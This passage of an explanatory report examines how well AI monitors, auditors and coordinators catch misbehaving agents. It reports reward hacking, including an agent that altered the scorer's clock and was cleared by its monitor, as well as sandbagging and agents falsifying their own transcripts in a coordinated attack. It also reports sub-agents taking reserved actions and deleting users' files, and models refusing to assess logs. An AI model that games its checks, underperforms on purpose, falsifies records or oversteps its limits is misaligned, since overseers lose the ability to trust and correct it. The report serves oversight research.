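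The user of such a monitor has to choose the score at which someone reviews the transcript. Lowering this threshold, like making a gate stricter, reduces misses but increases false alarms. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5 percent of harmless transcripts. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87 percent of the reward hacking and 78 percent of the sandbagging.

Some of the cases they missed were not subtle. In one, an agent that had to make a program run faster instead altered the clock that the scorer would read, so that the program would seem to run a thousand times faster than it did. The agent described the trick in a comment in its own code. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this transcript a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had made valid improvements without manipulating the scoring script or faking timers. A person who read only this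 verdict would have been worse off than with no report, because it specifically ruled out what the agent had done.

The score of 0 also means that a lower threshold would not have helped unless it flagged every transcript. METR found that monitors rarely gave scores between the two extremes, so the scores give a reader little help in deciding which verdicts to check.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026) reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They changed METR's prompt as little as they could and added a set of transcripts in which agents took risks while working for real users. On METR's transcripts, at the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80 percent of the sandbagging.

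Reward hacking leaves evidence in what the agent does. In one of the transcripts, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded it. The new code was visible, and every model that Hall and Thompson tested flagged the hack. An agent that sandbags may leave nothing to see but mediocre work. METR found that monitors were noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning, but that hiding it made little difference for reward hacking, although METR had few cases of reward hacking with visible reasoning to compare. Better models have helped much more with reward hacking than with sandbagging, probably because even a capable model can't recover evidence that the record doesn't contain.

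Both sets of results may be too favourable. METR points out that its sandbagging examples are often obvious because a model was following instructions to produce them, and that an agent with its own reasons to underperform could look just like a weaker model. METR also has few natural examples of reward hacking, so those rates are imprecise. But it put little effort into improving its prompts, and better ones might raise the catch rates.

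These tests also leave out models that refuse the task. Hall and Thompson tried two more of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to assess the transcripts, although a differently worded prompt might have worked. Willison recounts that Hugging Face's own security staff had the same problem during the attack when they tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves. Wijk and colleagues could use GPT-5.6 Sol properly only after OpenAI turned off the filters for them. A refusal is at least easy to notice, but it means that people under attack may be unable to use the best model for analysing the attack.

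### What a flag is worth when misconduct is rare

When misconduct is rare, most of a reporter's flags can be wrong, as can most of an approval gate's blocks. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and the reporter flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 80 transcripts and wrongly flag 495, so about 86 percent of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
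|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, about 14 percent, are correct. The reporter still saves people a lot of work, since they can find 80 of the 100 bad transcripts by reading 575 instead of 10,000. The other 20 are much harder to find because they are scattered among the 9,425 transcripts the reporter cleared, about one in every 470. People could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but they would have to read many more false alarms.

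For this reason, Hall and Thompson distinguish between two uses of an AI auditor. They do not consider the models they tested a feasible approach where it is very important to catch nearly every case. They find the same models extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, which doesn't require finding each instance. If the auditor's error rates are known, its mistakes can be subtracted. With a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

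share with misconduct = (share flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75 percent of the transcripts, and (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) gives the correct answer of 1 percent. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

When misconduct is rare, however, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate, because nearly all the flags are false. If the user assumed a rate of 5 percent but the auditor's real rate were 5.5 percent, the estimate would be about 1.7 percent. If the real rate were 4.5 percent, it would be about 0.3 percent. METR's 1,014 harmless transcripts are too few to measure the rate that precisely, since chance alone leaves a margin of more than a percentage point on either side of 5 percent. If a fifth of the transcripts were bad, the same half-point error would still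 leave the estimate between 19 and 21 percent. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds best for misconduct that is fairly common.

If an auditor's error rates stay the same, a rise in the share of transcripts it flags suggests that misconduct has risen, even if nobody knows the exact level. Tracking such trends is one aim of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which used AI judges on 8,600 real coding transcripts to look for agents that oversold their success or weakened the checks on their work. But comparisons over time are no longer valid if somebody replaces the auditor with a newer model, or if the agents begin to misbehave in ways it recognises less well.

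Misbehavior was common in the Hugging Face case. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack, so with the same hypothetical error rates, about 96 percent of flags would have been right. The investigators soon knew that many agents had misbehaved, but they needed to know what the agents had been trying to do together, which they could not learn by counting flags.

### What a report leaves out

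As with Docent's reports, citations let a reader check what a report includes but not what it leaves out. A reader may also notice a false statement because it conflicts with another part of the report or with something they already know, but an omission leaves the rest of the report consistent. To find it, the reader has to search the record without knowing where to look. This search takes longer as the record grows, even if the report is short enough to check every statement, and people needed the report because they couldn't read the record.

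*How good are slop-vestigators?* measures how much AI reporters leave out. Its title comes from Greenblatt's half-joking description of the Hugging Face investigation as a "slop-vestigation". The study uses a human report on another message board, which OpenAI agents had used on an obscure German wiki. The researchers listed 38 findings from that report and confirmed that each could be discovered from the logs. They then gave the logs to twelve models and asked each to work out what had happened and why, in a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words. Another AI model compared these reports with the list.

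The top models covered up to 51 percent of the findings. More time usually helped. On the study's overall score, which combined coverage with the quality of the summary, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 29 percent with ten minutes to 48.6 percent with two hours. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4 percent, partly because it was worse at choosing what to include. When asked for a longer report of 5,000 words, Astra increased its coverage by 6 percentage points, twice the next largest gain. It had therefore found things in the logs that it left out of the shorter report, and a reader of the shorter report could not have known they were missing.

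The original word limit was probably too tight because it was based on an AI agent's miscount of the human report. The report has about 5,000 words of prose, but the agent stopped partway through and returned about 2,500. The researchers realised this only later, according to the discussion below *How good are slop-vestigators?* Longer reports brought modest gains, which suggests that the limit explains only a small part of the missing findings.

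The figure of about half is rough, for two reasons. The list contains only what the human investigators reported, so a model got no credit for discovering something true that they had missed. And although the AI grader's scores were close to the researchers' own in 26 of 30 cases, the researchers had seen the grader's scores when they settled on theirs. Still, the models left out some important facts. OpenAI's models, for example, were much less likely than others to report that the agents came from inside an AI company, even when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic.

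An AI reporter can also pick out the right evidence but fail to report what it means. In an Anthropic experiment with three models that engaged in sabotage, an automated auditor identified only one of them in its measurements or its written report. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated auditor had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

Sometimes the missing facts are not in the record. The models in the wiki study were given a fixed set of logs, but Wijk and colleagues first had to find out how much of the incident their data covered. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI later said they had roughly 30 percent of it. They warned in their draft that they could be missing important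 events, and OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

The investigators first took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage in some joint project. From the larger set of transcripts, they learned that it was part of an agent's name, and that this agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Greenblatt wrote that until almost the end of the investigation, they did not have parts of the story they now consider key. Even a perfectly faithful summary of the first 285 transcripts would have left most of this out.

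One partial remedy is to make the reporter answer every question on a fixed list, even when the answer is "nothing found". This turns an omission into a statement that somebody can check. For example, o4-mini's verdict on the altered clock stated that the agent had not faked any timers, so a reader could have exposed the error by searching the code for "time". If the monitor had merely praised the agent's improvements, the reader would have had no reason to search. The wiki study predicts that models would do quite well if asked whether particular claims about the incident were true, but it did not test this.

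But someone has to think of the questions. The writer Sloan observes in *Digital pantograph* that a model which reads documents to answer questions returns answers to those questions, while a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. This happened in the Hugging Face investigation, where Wijk and colleagues ran a sweep for deception that did not pick up that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found examples only when they followed up on the sweep's results. They then added a sweep that asked about tampering directly, which found at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of falsified entries but still missed several cases they already knew about.

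## How does an intermediary's error spread through the system?

An intermediary's error can spread in four directions: down to the agents it instructs, up to the people who read its reports, across all the agents it serves, and forward in time as later work builds on it. Downward spread is the best measured. A benchmark of 600 harmless office tasks tested how often AI agents took an action that the user had reserved. They did so in 0.4 percent of tasks when working alone and in 11.7 percent when the same models worked under a coordinator. But coordinators also catch some errors, mainly factual ones in the work that agents return to them.

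### Downward: a misreading becomes an instruction

In July 2026, the developer Joey Kudish said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a task correctly and then started a cleanup nobody had requested. It gave an incorrect or incomplete path to a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a job), and the sub-agent began deleting files from Kudish's home directory (Ticong, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, 2026). Kudish recovered the files from backups.

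In a better-known case from the same month, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files on a Mac when a sub-agent deleted the home folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the sub-agent reportedly misread $HOME, the variable for that folder. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, said that in most such cases the model had tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder and then deleted the real one by mistake. This case is weaker evidence about handoffs because an agent working alone could make the same mistake. In Kudish's case, the sub-agent may have done exactly what its instruction specified.

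Intermediaries also omit ordinary details when they hand off work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a coordinator, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that had to build a tool for reviewing contracts. The coordinator's instructions specified that uploaded files would arrive in a field named "file_data", but the coordinator left this name out when it briefed the coding sub-agent. The sub-agent guessed three other names, so the finished tool never received the contract.

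A test run would probably expose a missing field name, but a handoff that gives an instruction more authority than it deserves is harder to notice. In the earlier example, the coordinator turned "clean up old branches" into an order to delete remote branches older than ninety days. It chose "remote" and "ninety days" itself, but because the sub-agent receives the order instead of the user's message, both details look like the user's wishes.

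Anthropic therefore has auto mode check a handoff at both ends. When the coordinator hands work out, the gate still has the user's real messages, so it can compare the instruction with them and refuse the handoff. When the sub-agent finishes, the gate reviews everything it did, because a web page or file may have hijacked a sub-agent that started out harmless. If the gate finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results and passes them to the coordinator rather than discarding them.

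The outgoing check is more useful because it comes before any damage. But it requires the gate to judge what the user consented to, which is where auto mode makes most of its mistakes. The return check comes after the sub-agent has acted, and its warning goes to another AI system that may not respond well. Anthropic's account of auto mode gives no catch rate for either check.

Sub-agents seldom object to a bad instruction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains this with the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. An AI agent's safety training and system instructions set the limits of its zone. If A instructs B and B instructs C, a slightly wrong instruction can fall inside both B's and C's zones, and each agent passes it on as an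 "unthinking router". Deleting old branches is routine work for a coding agent, so no safety rule would stop it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents have some "cognitive friction", meaning that they should recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a human. They did not test this proposal.

### How often a limit survives the handoffs

The simplest model of a chain gives every handoff the same chance of losing something. If each handoff keeps a constraint, such as "don't send anything before I approve it", with probability *p*, then:

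chance that the constraint survives *n* handoffs = *p*ⁿ

If a constraint has a 98 percent chance of surviving each handoff, it survives ten handoffs about 82 percent of the time. This assumes that every handoff is equally risky, that losses are independent, and that no later agent restores a lost constraint.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the first assumption. In each of its 600 tasks, the user asks for some preparatory work and reserves certain further steps. For example, an agent that has to draft a referral letter also has access to the tool that faxes it. None of the tasks involves an attacker. Averaged over five models, a network of equal agents took reserved actions in 0.7 percent of tasks, about as rarely as a single agent, while systems with a coordinator did so in 11.7 percent. But the systems with a coordinator also completed 97 percent of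 the tasks, compared with about 86 percent for the other arrangements.

The violations rose from 2.7 percent of tasks with one layer of coordinators to 19.8 percent with three, while completion rose by only 4.6 percentage points. With three layers, about 72 percent of the lost constraints disappeared at the first handoff, whereas a constant loss rate over three handoffs would have put only about a third of them there. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra layers mostly add agents that can act after a constraint has already been lost. The deeper systems also had more handoffs and more access to tools, so depth may not be the only cause.

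But lost constraints can't explain all the violations. With the model Qwen3.7 Plus under three layers, agents took reserved actions in 33.5 percent of tasks, but the AI judge found the constraint weakened or missing in only 1.3 percent. The judge overlooked about a sixth of the losses in a human-labelled sample, far too few to account for the gap. In most of the tasks with violations, the constraint apparently reached the agent and the agent acted anyway, possibly because it took the coordinator's instruction for the user's approval.

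How often sub-agents took reserved actions also depended on which models were paired. GPT-5.6 Sol often dropped the constraint when it delegated, but sub-agents that also ran on Sol took reserved actions in only 1 percent of tasks. Under the same coordinator, sub-agents running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano took them in 24.9 percent. Teams made up entirely of Nano averaged about 9 percent, so replacing their coordinator with the stronger model made the system less safe. Testing either model alone would not have predicted this.

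A handoff can also weaken a constraint while still mentioning it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,296 runs in which a reviewer model had correctly found an obstacle, such as a missing security approval for sharing a document. A second model call wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without access to the full policy. When the handoff stated the obstacle in full, no run ended in a forbidden action. When the handoff deferred responsibility for the obstacle, it weakened the obstacle in 76.7 percent of runs, and 60.8 percent ended in a forbidden action. Repeated summarising weakened the obstacle in 97.2 percent of runs but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9 percent.

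Ordinary handoffs may do better than this, because the researchers chose kinds of rewriting that were likely to weaken the description of the obstacle, and told the last model that it need not stop for mere caveats. Although the handoff was nearly always damaged in the summarised runs, the action was acceptable in roughly two-thirds of them. A company that checks only its agents' final actions would therefore not discover the problem until a damaged handoff led to an unacceptable action.

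### Upward: a missing fact leads to a wrong decision

A person can make a reasonable decision based on a report and still be wrong because the report left something out. Suppose a new bank customer has the same name as a foreign politician. A sub-agent finds that their dates of birth and nationalities differ, so they are different people, but it reports only that the names match. A bank officer who relies on the report then delays the customer's account.

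Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, ran AI systems through 100 variants of such cases, with an AI system making the final decision in place of the officer. They counted how often a relevant fact that one agent had found was missing from every handoff on its way to the decision. On an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, a coordinator with sub-agents lost 22 of the 26 facts (85 percent) that had to cross two handoffs, and a fixed sequence of three agents lost 9 of 16. On the stronger GPT-4.1 mini, the coordinator lost 1 of 18 and the fixed sequence lost 1 of 30. A single agent lost none because it had no handoffs.

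The samples are small and both models are old. The test also looked for particular keywords, so it may have counted some paraphrased facts as lost. Better models probably lose fewer facts, but Li and Wang did not test the strongest ones.

On the weaker model, the coordinator's team found a relevant fact in 27 of the 100 cases, compared with 16 for the single agent, but it lost 22 of those facts before the decision. Losing a sign of risk caused the system to miss an alarm, and losing a reason to clear the customer caused it to raise a false one. Making the decision-maker more cautious would reduce missed alarms but increase false ones.

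A sub-agent may also fail to report that it couldn't do something. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, a sub-agent could not open a web page because the site blocked automated visitors. The sub-agent didn't report this, so the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. A person waiting for the answer might conclude that the information doesn't exist.

An accurate report doesn't help if the coordinator rejects it. In another run from the same study, a sub-agent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The coordinator believed the date was 2022 and decided that the sub-agent was wrong, although its instructions described the sub-agent as the specialist in factual questions. The friction that Tomašev and colleagues recommend would have to be selective, or agents would question correct work too.

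### Across: one reviewer serves many agents

An intermediary that serves many agents can make the same mistake for all of them. Suppose a company allows agents to reset its test servers, and the intermediary that approves their requests wrongly treats one customer-facing server as a test server. Every agent it serves can now reset that server.

Suppose 100 agents each have their own reviewer, and another 100 agents share one. Every reviewer has a 1 percent chance, on any given day, of a fault that makes it approve everything.

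| | 100 separate reviewers | One shared reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unprotected agents | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one agent is unprotected | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are unprotected | practically zero | 1% |

If harm simply adds up, the two arrangements do the same harm on average. The shared reviewer is worse if 100 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times the harm of one, as when the agents delete both the data and every backup. It is also harder to judge from experience, since it works for everybody on 99 days out of 100. But people are more likely to notice when all their agents fail together, and they have only one reviewer to repair.

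The calculation assumes that separate reviewers fail independently, but reviewers at different companies may still share a fault. Anthropic gives every user of auto mode the same instructions, apart from three sections that users can change, so a flaw in the fixed part would affect them all. The home-folder deletions were a small example of a shared fault, in which agents running the same model made the same error on different users' machines. The agents themselves made that error, and in most cases no reviewer was involved. OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

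### Forward: later work builds on the mistake

Stored errors can outlast the conversations where they began. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

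The error spread across as well as forward, because any agent that came upon the file could pick it up without receiving a message. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a simple model of such repeated exposure. In each round, every agent that supplies input to another has one independent chance, with probability β, of getting it to accept a false claim. After *r* rounds with *k* such agents, the chance that it has accepted the claim at some point is:

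1 − (1 − β)^(*kr*)

If β is 0.2, one source convinces the agent within five rounds about 67 percent of the time, and two sources do so about 89 percent of the time. The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high for an agent that has already checked the claim and found it false, but the assumption fits agents that reread the same file without remembering why they doubted it.

Pranav V and colleagues point out that an assumption in software development may do no harm while agents are still discussing a design. It starts to matter when another agent writes code that depends on it and later agents treat that code as settled. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

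*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how damage builds up in a document over many edits. The study tested 19 models in 52 professional fields, using pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference in content is damage. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average.

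The table compares these results with those expected if damage continued at the rate seen in the first two edits. The chain calculation also assumes a constant rate.

| Model | Intact after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |

The damage slowed, perhaps because the most fragile content broke first. Early results didn't reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91 percent of the content after two edits but finished at 48 and 64 percent. Although these models are no longer the best available and the experiment had no coordinator, it still shows why stored work needs checking. The errors were few but severe, and the models did not flag them. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss.

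### Errors that a coordinator catches

A coordinator that compares its workers' results can stop errors before they reach the person. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a simple theorem about this. Suppose *n* agents each do a separate part of a job and make an error with probability *p*, and a single surviving error spoils the result. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, the job fails with probability:

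1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

With four agents that each have a 5 percent error rate, the job fails 18.5 percent of the time without a coordinator. A coordinator that catches 75 percent of errors reduces this to 4.9 percent, about the risk of one agent working alone. The theorem assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the coordinator is equally good at catching all of them. It also leaves out any errors that the coordinator adds.

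*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared real systems in 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and three families of models, with the same computing budget for each arrangement. Its best-known result is that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the length of the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the systems failed. They did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the systems.

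The failure rates are easier to interpret. A single agent failed on 53 percent of tasks, separate agents on 63 percent, and agents under a coordinator on 54 percent. The coordinator therefore undid nearly all the harm of splitting up the work, but the system did no better than one agent. The comparison with separate agents also overstates the coordinator's benefit, because the separate agents' answers were joined together without being compared.

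These averages combine tasks with very different results. Performance under a coordinator rose by 81 percent in financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. It fell by 50 percent in a planning game where each step depended on the one before.

The coordinator was best at catching omissions and contradictions. With a coordinator, agents failed to use established information in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for a single agent. Contradictions fell from between 12.3 and 18.7 percent to 9.1 percent.

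Kim and colleagues' coordinators caught omissions, probably because they could compare several workers' results, whereas coordinators in Xu and colleagues' tests lost the user's constraints. When a coordinator drops a constraint from its instructions, none of the workers receive it, so their results can agree perfectly even though the constraint is missing.

### What limits the spread

The most direct protection against this is to check actions against the user's original request. Xu and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In the first, a separate AI agent turned the original request into a rule for each tool, and the system checked every action against those rules. This reduced violations in all six configurations of models and lowered the share of tasks completed by only 1.6 percentage points. In the second, the agents passed the rules down the chain and could tighten but not loosen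 them. This eliminated violations but blocked up to 54.5 percent of the actions the work required, because agents tightened the rules without information about what later agents would need.

Protecting the message in transit is not enough if the coordinator has already misread the request. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a coordinator copy out each of the user's requirements word for word and add a condition for each that code could check. Software then signed the list cryptographically, so that any later change could be detected, and checked the final decision against it. On the small model Qwen3-8B, unsafe decisions under attack fell from 69.4 to 9.0 percent. But when an attacker added one line before the signing, unsafe decisions rose from 14.6 to 37.5 percent, and on another small model, Gemma 4 12B, from 16.7 to 97.2 percent. In all these unsafe decisions,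 the list was already wrong when the software signed it.

Work can also stop at a handoff until somebody supplies what is missing. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request on as plain text, the booking agent treats the traveller as an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the handoff is a form with a field for the departure airport, the agent stops and asks when that field is empty. In one of Sun and colleagues' repair tests, adding an explicit label marking the obstacle as one that must stop the work cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero. Adding only the missing requirement left it at 73.4 percent.

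Such stops have to respond to the right signal. Auto mode returns to the user after repeated blocks, but a chain in which the gate approves every wrong step never reaches that limit. Stops also take time. Chen and colleagues devised a stricter check on the coordinator's list that caught all the lines they had inserted, but on Qwen3-8B it also refused 45.8 percent of harmless requests.

Errors that get past these checks do less lasting harm if people can undo them. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore put stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. For long tasks, Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints so that people can return the agents to an earlier state. Kudish's backups worked because the deletion was obvious. When damage is silent, as in Laban and colleagues' documents,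 somebody first has to notice it and work out which version is still sound. The checkpoint has to cover the agents' memories as well as their files. Deleting the empty contact list in AI Village would not have removed the agents' notes about it, so they could have started looking for it again.

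## Is the intermediary independent of the agents it stands over?

An intermediary is usually only partly independent of the agents it stands over. Language models tend to fail on the same cases, even when different companies built them, so an intermediary catches fewer of an agent's errors than its general accuracy suggests. Many models also judge their own work more leniently than other judges do. Either problem can occur without the other. An intermediary can misread "old branches" the same way the agent did without having any reason to favour the agent, or it can notice the mistake and excuse it.

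### How much shared errors cost

Suppose an agent errs in a share *a* of cases, and the intermediary would misjudge a share *m* of the same cases. Here *m* counts false alarms as well as misses. If the errors are unrelated, both systems err in a share *am*. In general:

chance that both err = *am* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)*m*(1 − *m*))

The correlation *r* is 0 if the two systems err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. The formula follows from the definition of correlation without further assumptions.

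If the agent and the intermediary each err in 5 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both err in 0.25 percent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err in about 2.6 percent, ten times as often. Those cases make up more than half of the agent's errors, and the intermediary misses them even though it is right 95 percent of the time overall. A tester who measured the intermediary on some other system's errors would not discover this.

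Correlation between the intermediary's errors and the agents' errors matters more as the systems improve. If the intermediary and an agent each err 1 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.5 makes joint errors about fifty times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The reliability calculations assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

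Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the statistics in the paper imply that independent failures would have coincided on about 126.

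One program from the University of California passed 99.9 percent of the tests, but it failed all 323 tests that one of the University of Virginia's programs failed. The first program would have been useless for checking the second unless their wrong answers differed. Yet the correlation between the two, by the formula above, was only about 0.59.

The students made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder, not because they had copied from each other. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight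 & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs then failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

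Switching suppliers reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) among pairs from different systems.

Even so, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. A single intermediary can't use this method, because when it disagrees with the agent there is no majority, and somebody has to find out which of them is wrong.

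### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On another set, whose questions mostly offered more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

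Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by luck, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two models reach:

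similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even though they compared each model only with models from other developers.

These models are old, but newer studies have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations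 of 0.1 to 0.3.

Small models asked for rough numerical estimates did somewhat better. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors had a correlation of about 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and 0.59 between different models. Even at 0.59, thirty estimates carry only about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

None of these figures can serve as *r* in the formula. The multiple-choice studies measured which wrong answer two models chose when both failed, not how often both failed. The other two measured the size of numerical errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) provides a closer substitute. In that study, twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs from different models achieved 43 to 44 percent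 of the gain in reliability that independence would have given. When one model wrote the whole group, the figure fell below 30 percent. Using different models is therefore worthwhile, but the gain is less than half of what multiplying their error rates would predict.

Some shared errors also come from unclear instructions. Ron and colleagues traced part of the overlap in their experiment to an ambiguous passage in the specification. If a programmer types "clean up old branches", the agent and the gate receive the same vague instruction, and a gate from another company would have no more information about what the programmer meant.

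### A supervisor with something to gain

An intermediary that makes the same errors as an agent has no stake in those errors, but economists have studied supervisors who do. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; published as a journal article in 1986) models an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent knows how easy the job is, but the principal doesn't. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of this, which they can hide but not forge.

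Suppose that digging a foundation costs a builder $10,000 if the ground is rocky and $6,000 if it is soft, and that only the builder knows which. An owner who wants the work done in either case has to pay $10,000, so on soft ground the builder keeps an extra $4,000. If a surveyor proves that the ground is soft, the owner can pay $6,000 instead. The builder would therefore pay the surveyor up to $4,000 to report that the survey was inconclusive, and both would profit.

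The owner can prevent this by paying the surveyor more for honesty than the bribe would, but a $4,000 reward uses up everything the owner would have saved from the proof. A smaller reward is enough if bribery is difficult. For example, if half the bribe's value is spent on keeping it secret, the owner needs to offer only $2,000. The owner can also cut the surveyor's basic fee to offset the rewards. But then the surveyor's income depends on the luck of finding proof, and a cautious surveyor will want extra pay for that risk.

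Tirole's principal can also demand less output when the agent describes the job as hard. This makes the lie less profitable and so reduces the bribe the agent can afford, but the principal loses output on jobs that really are hard. Tirole concluded that coalitions between supervisor and agent can considerably reduce both the supervisor's effort and communication within the organisation.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to agents who pay the supervisor to stop monitoring them, so there is no finding to hide.

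The information gap in Tirole's model also exists with AI systems, because a person who relies on an AI intermediary sees only its report, and the intermediary can withhold what it found. The model's payments mostly have no equivalent. An AI intermediary draws no wage, and an agent has no obvious way to bribe it or to enforce a deal. Developers can reward an intermediary during training for finding errors, but this shapes its behavior rather than giving it an offer to weigh against a bribe. The model also assumes that an intermediary can hide evidence but not misread or invent it, and an AI intermediary can do all three.

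An intermediary that isn't bribed has less reason to deceive anyone. But if it goes easy on an agent because the agent's work looks familiar, the principal can't fix this by outbidding the agent, since nobody is paying for the leniency.

### Leniency towards their own work

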